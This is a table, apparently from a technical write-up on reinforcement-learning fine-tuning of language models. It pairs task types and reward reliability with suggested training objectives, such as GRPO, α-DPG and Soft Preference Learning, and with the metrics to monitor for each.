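| Task | Reward | Samples used | Reasonable first choice | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic result or refusal | Reliable | One | Standard objective, with no reward for variety | Accuracy on new prompts |
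| Proof or program | Reliable | One | GRPO, or α-DPG with α near 1 | Loss of methods needed for later training |
| Proof or program | Reliable | Dozens or more, keeping any success | α-DPG with a lower α, or Conditional KL | Pass@k at the k the product will use |
| Molecules or hypotheses that software can match | Reliable, with zero for bad answers | Many | IPS-GRPO or a reward for sets | Group size and wrongly accepted answers |
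| Short answers that should be equally likely | Reliable | One each for many users | Software that draws at random, or MARA | The share of each answer |
| Stories and poems | Reward model | One each for many users | Temperature with a cut-off, then Soft Preference Learning with λ slightly above β | Incoherent text |
| Contested moral question | Divided human labels | One each for many users | One response that gives several views | Whether minority reasons appear |
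| Any task with many answers | Unreliable | Any number | A better reward, with a KL penalty in the meantime | Unusual responses with high rewards |
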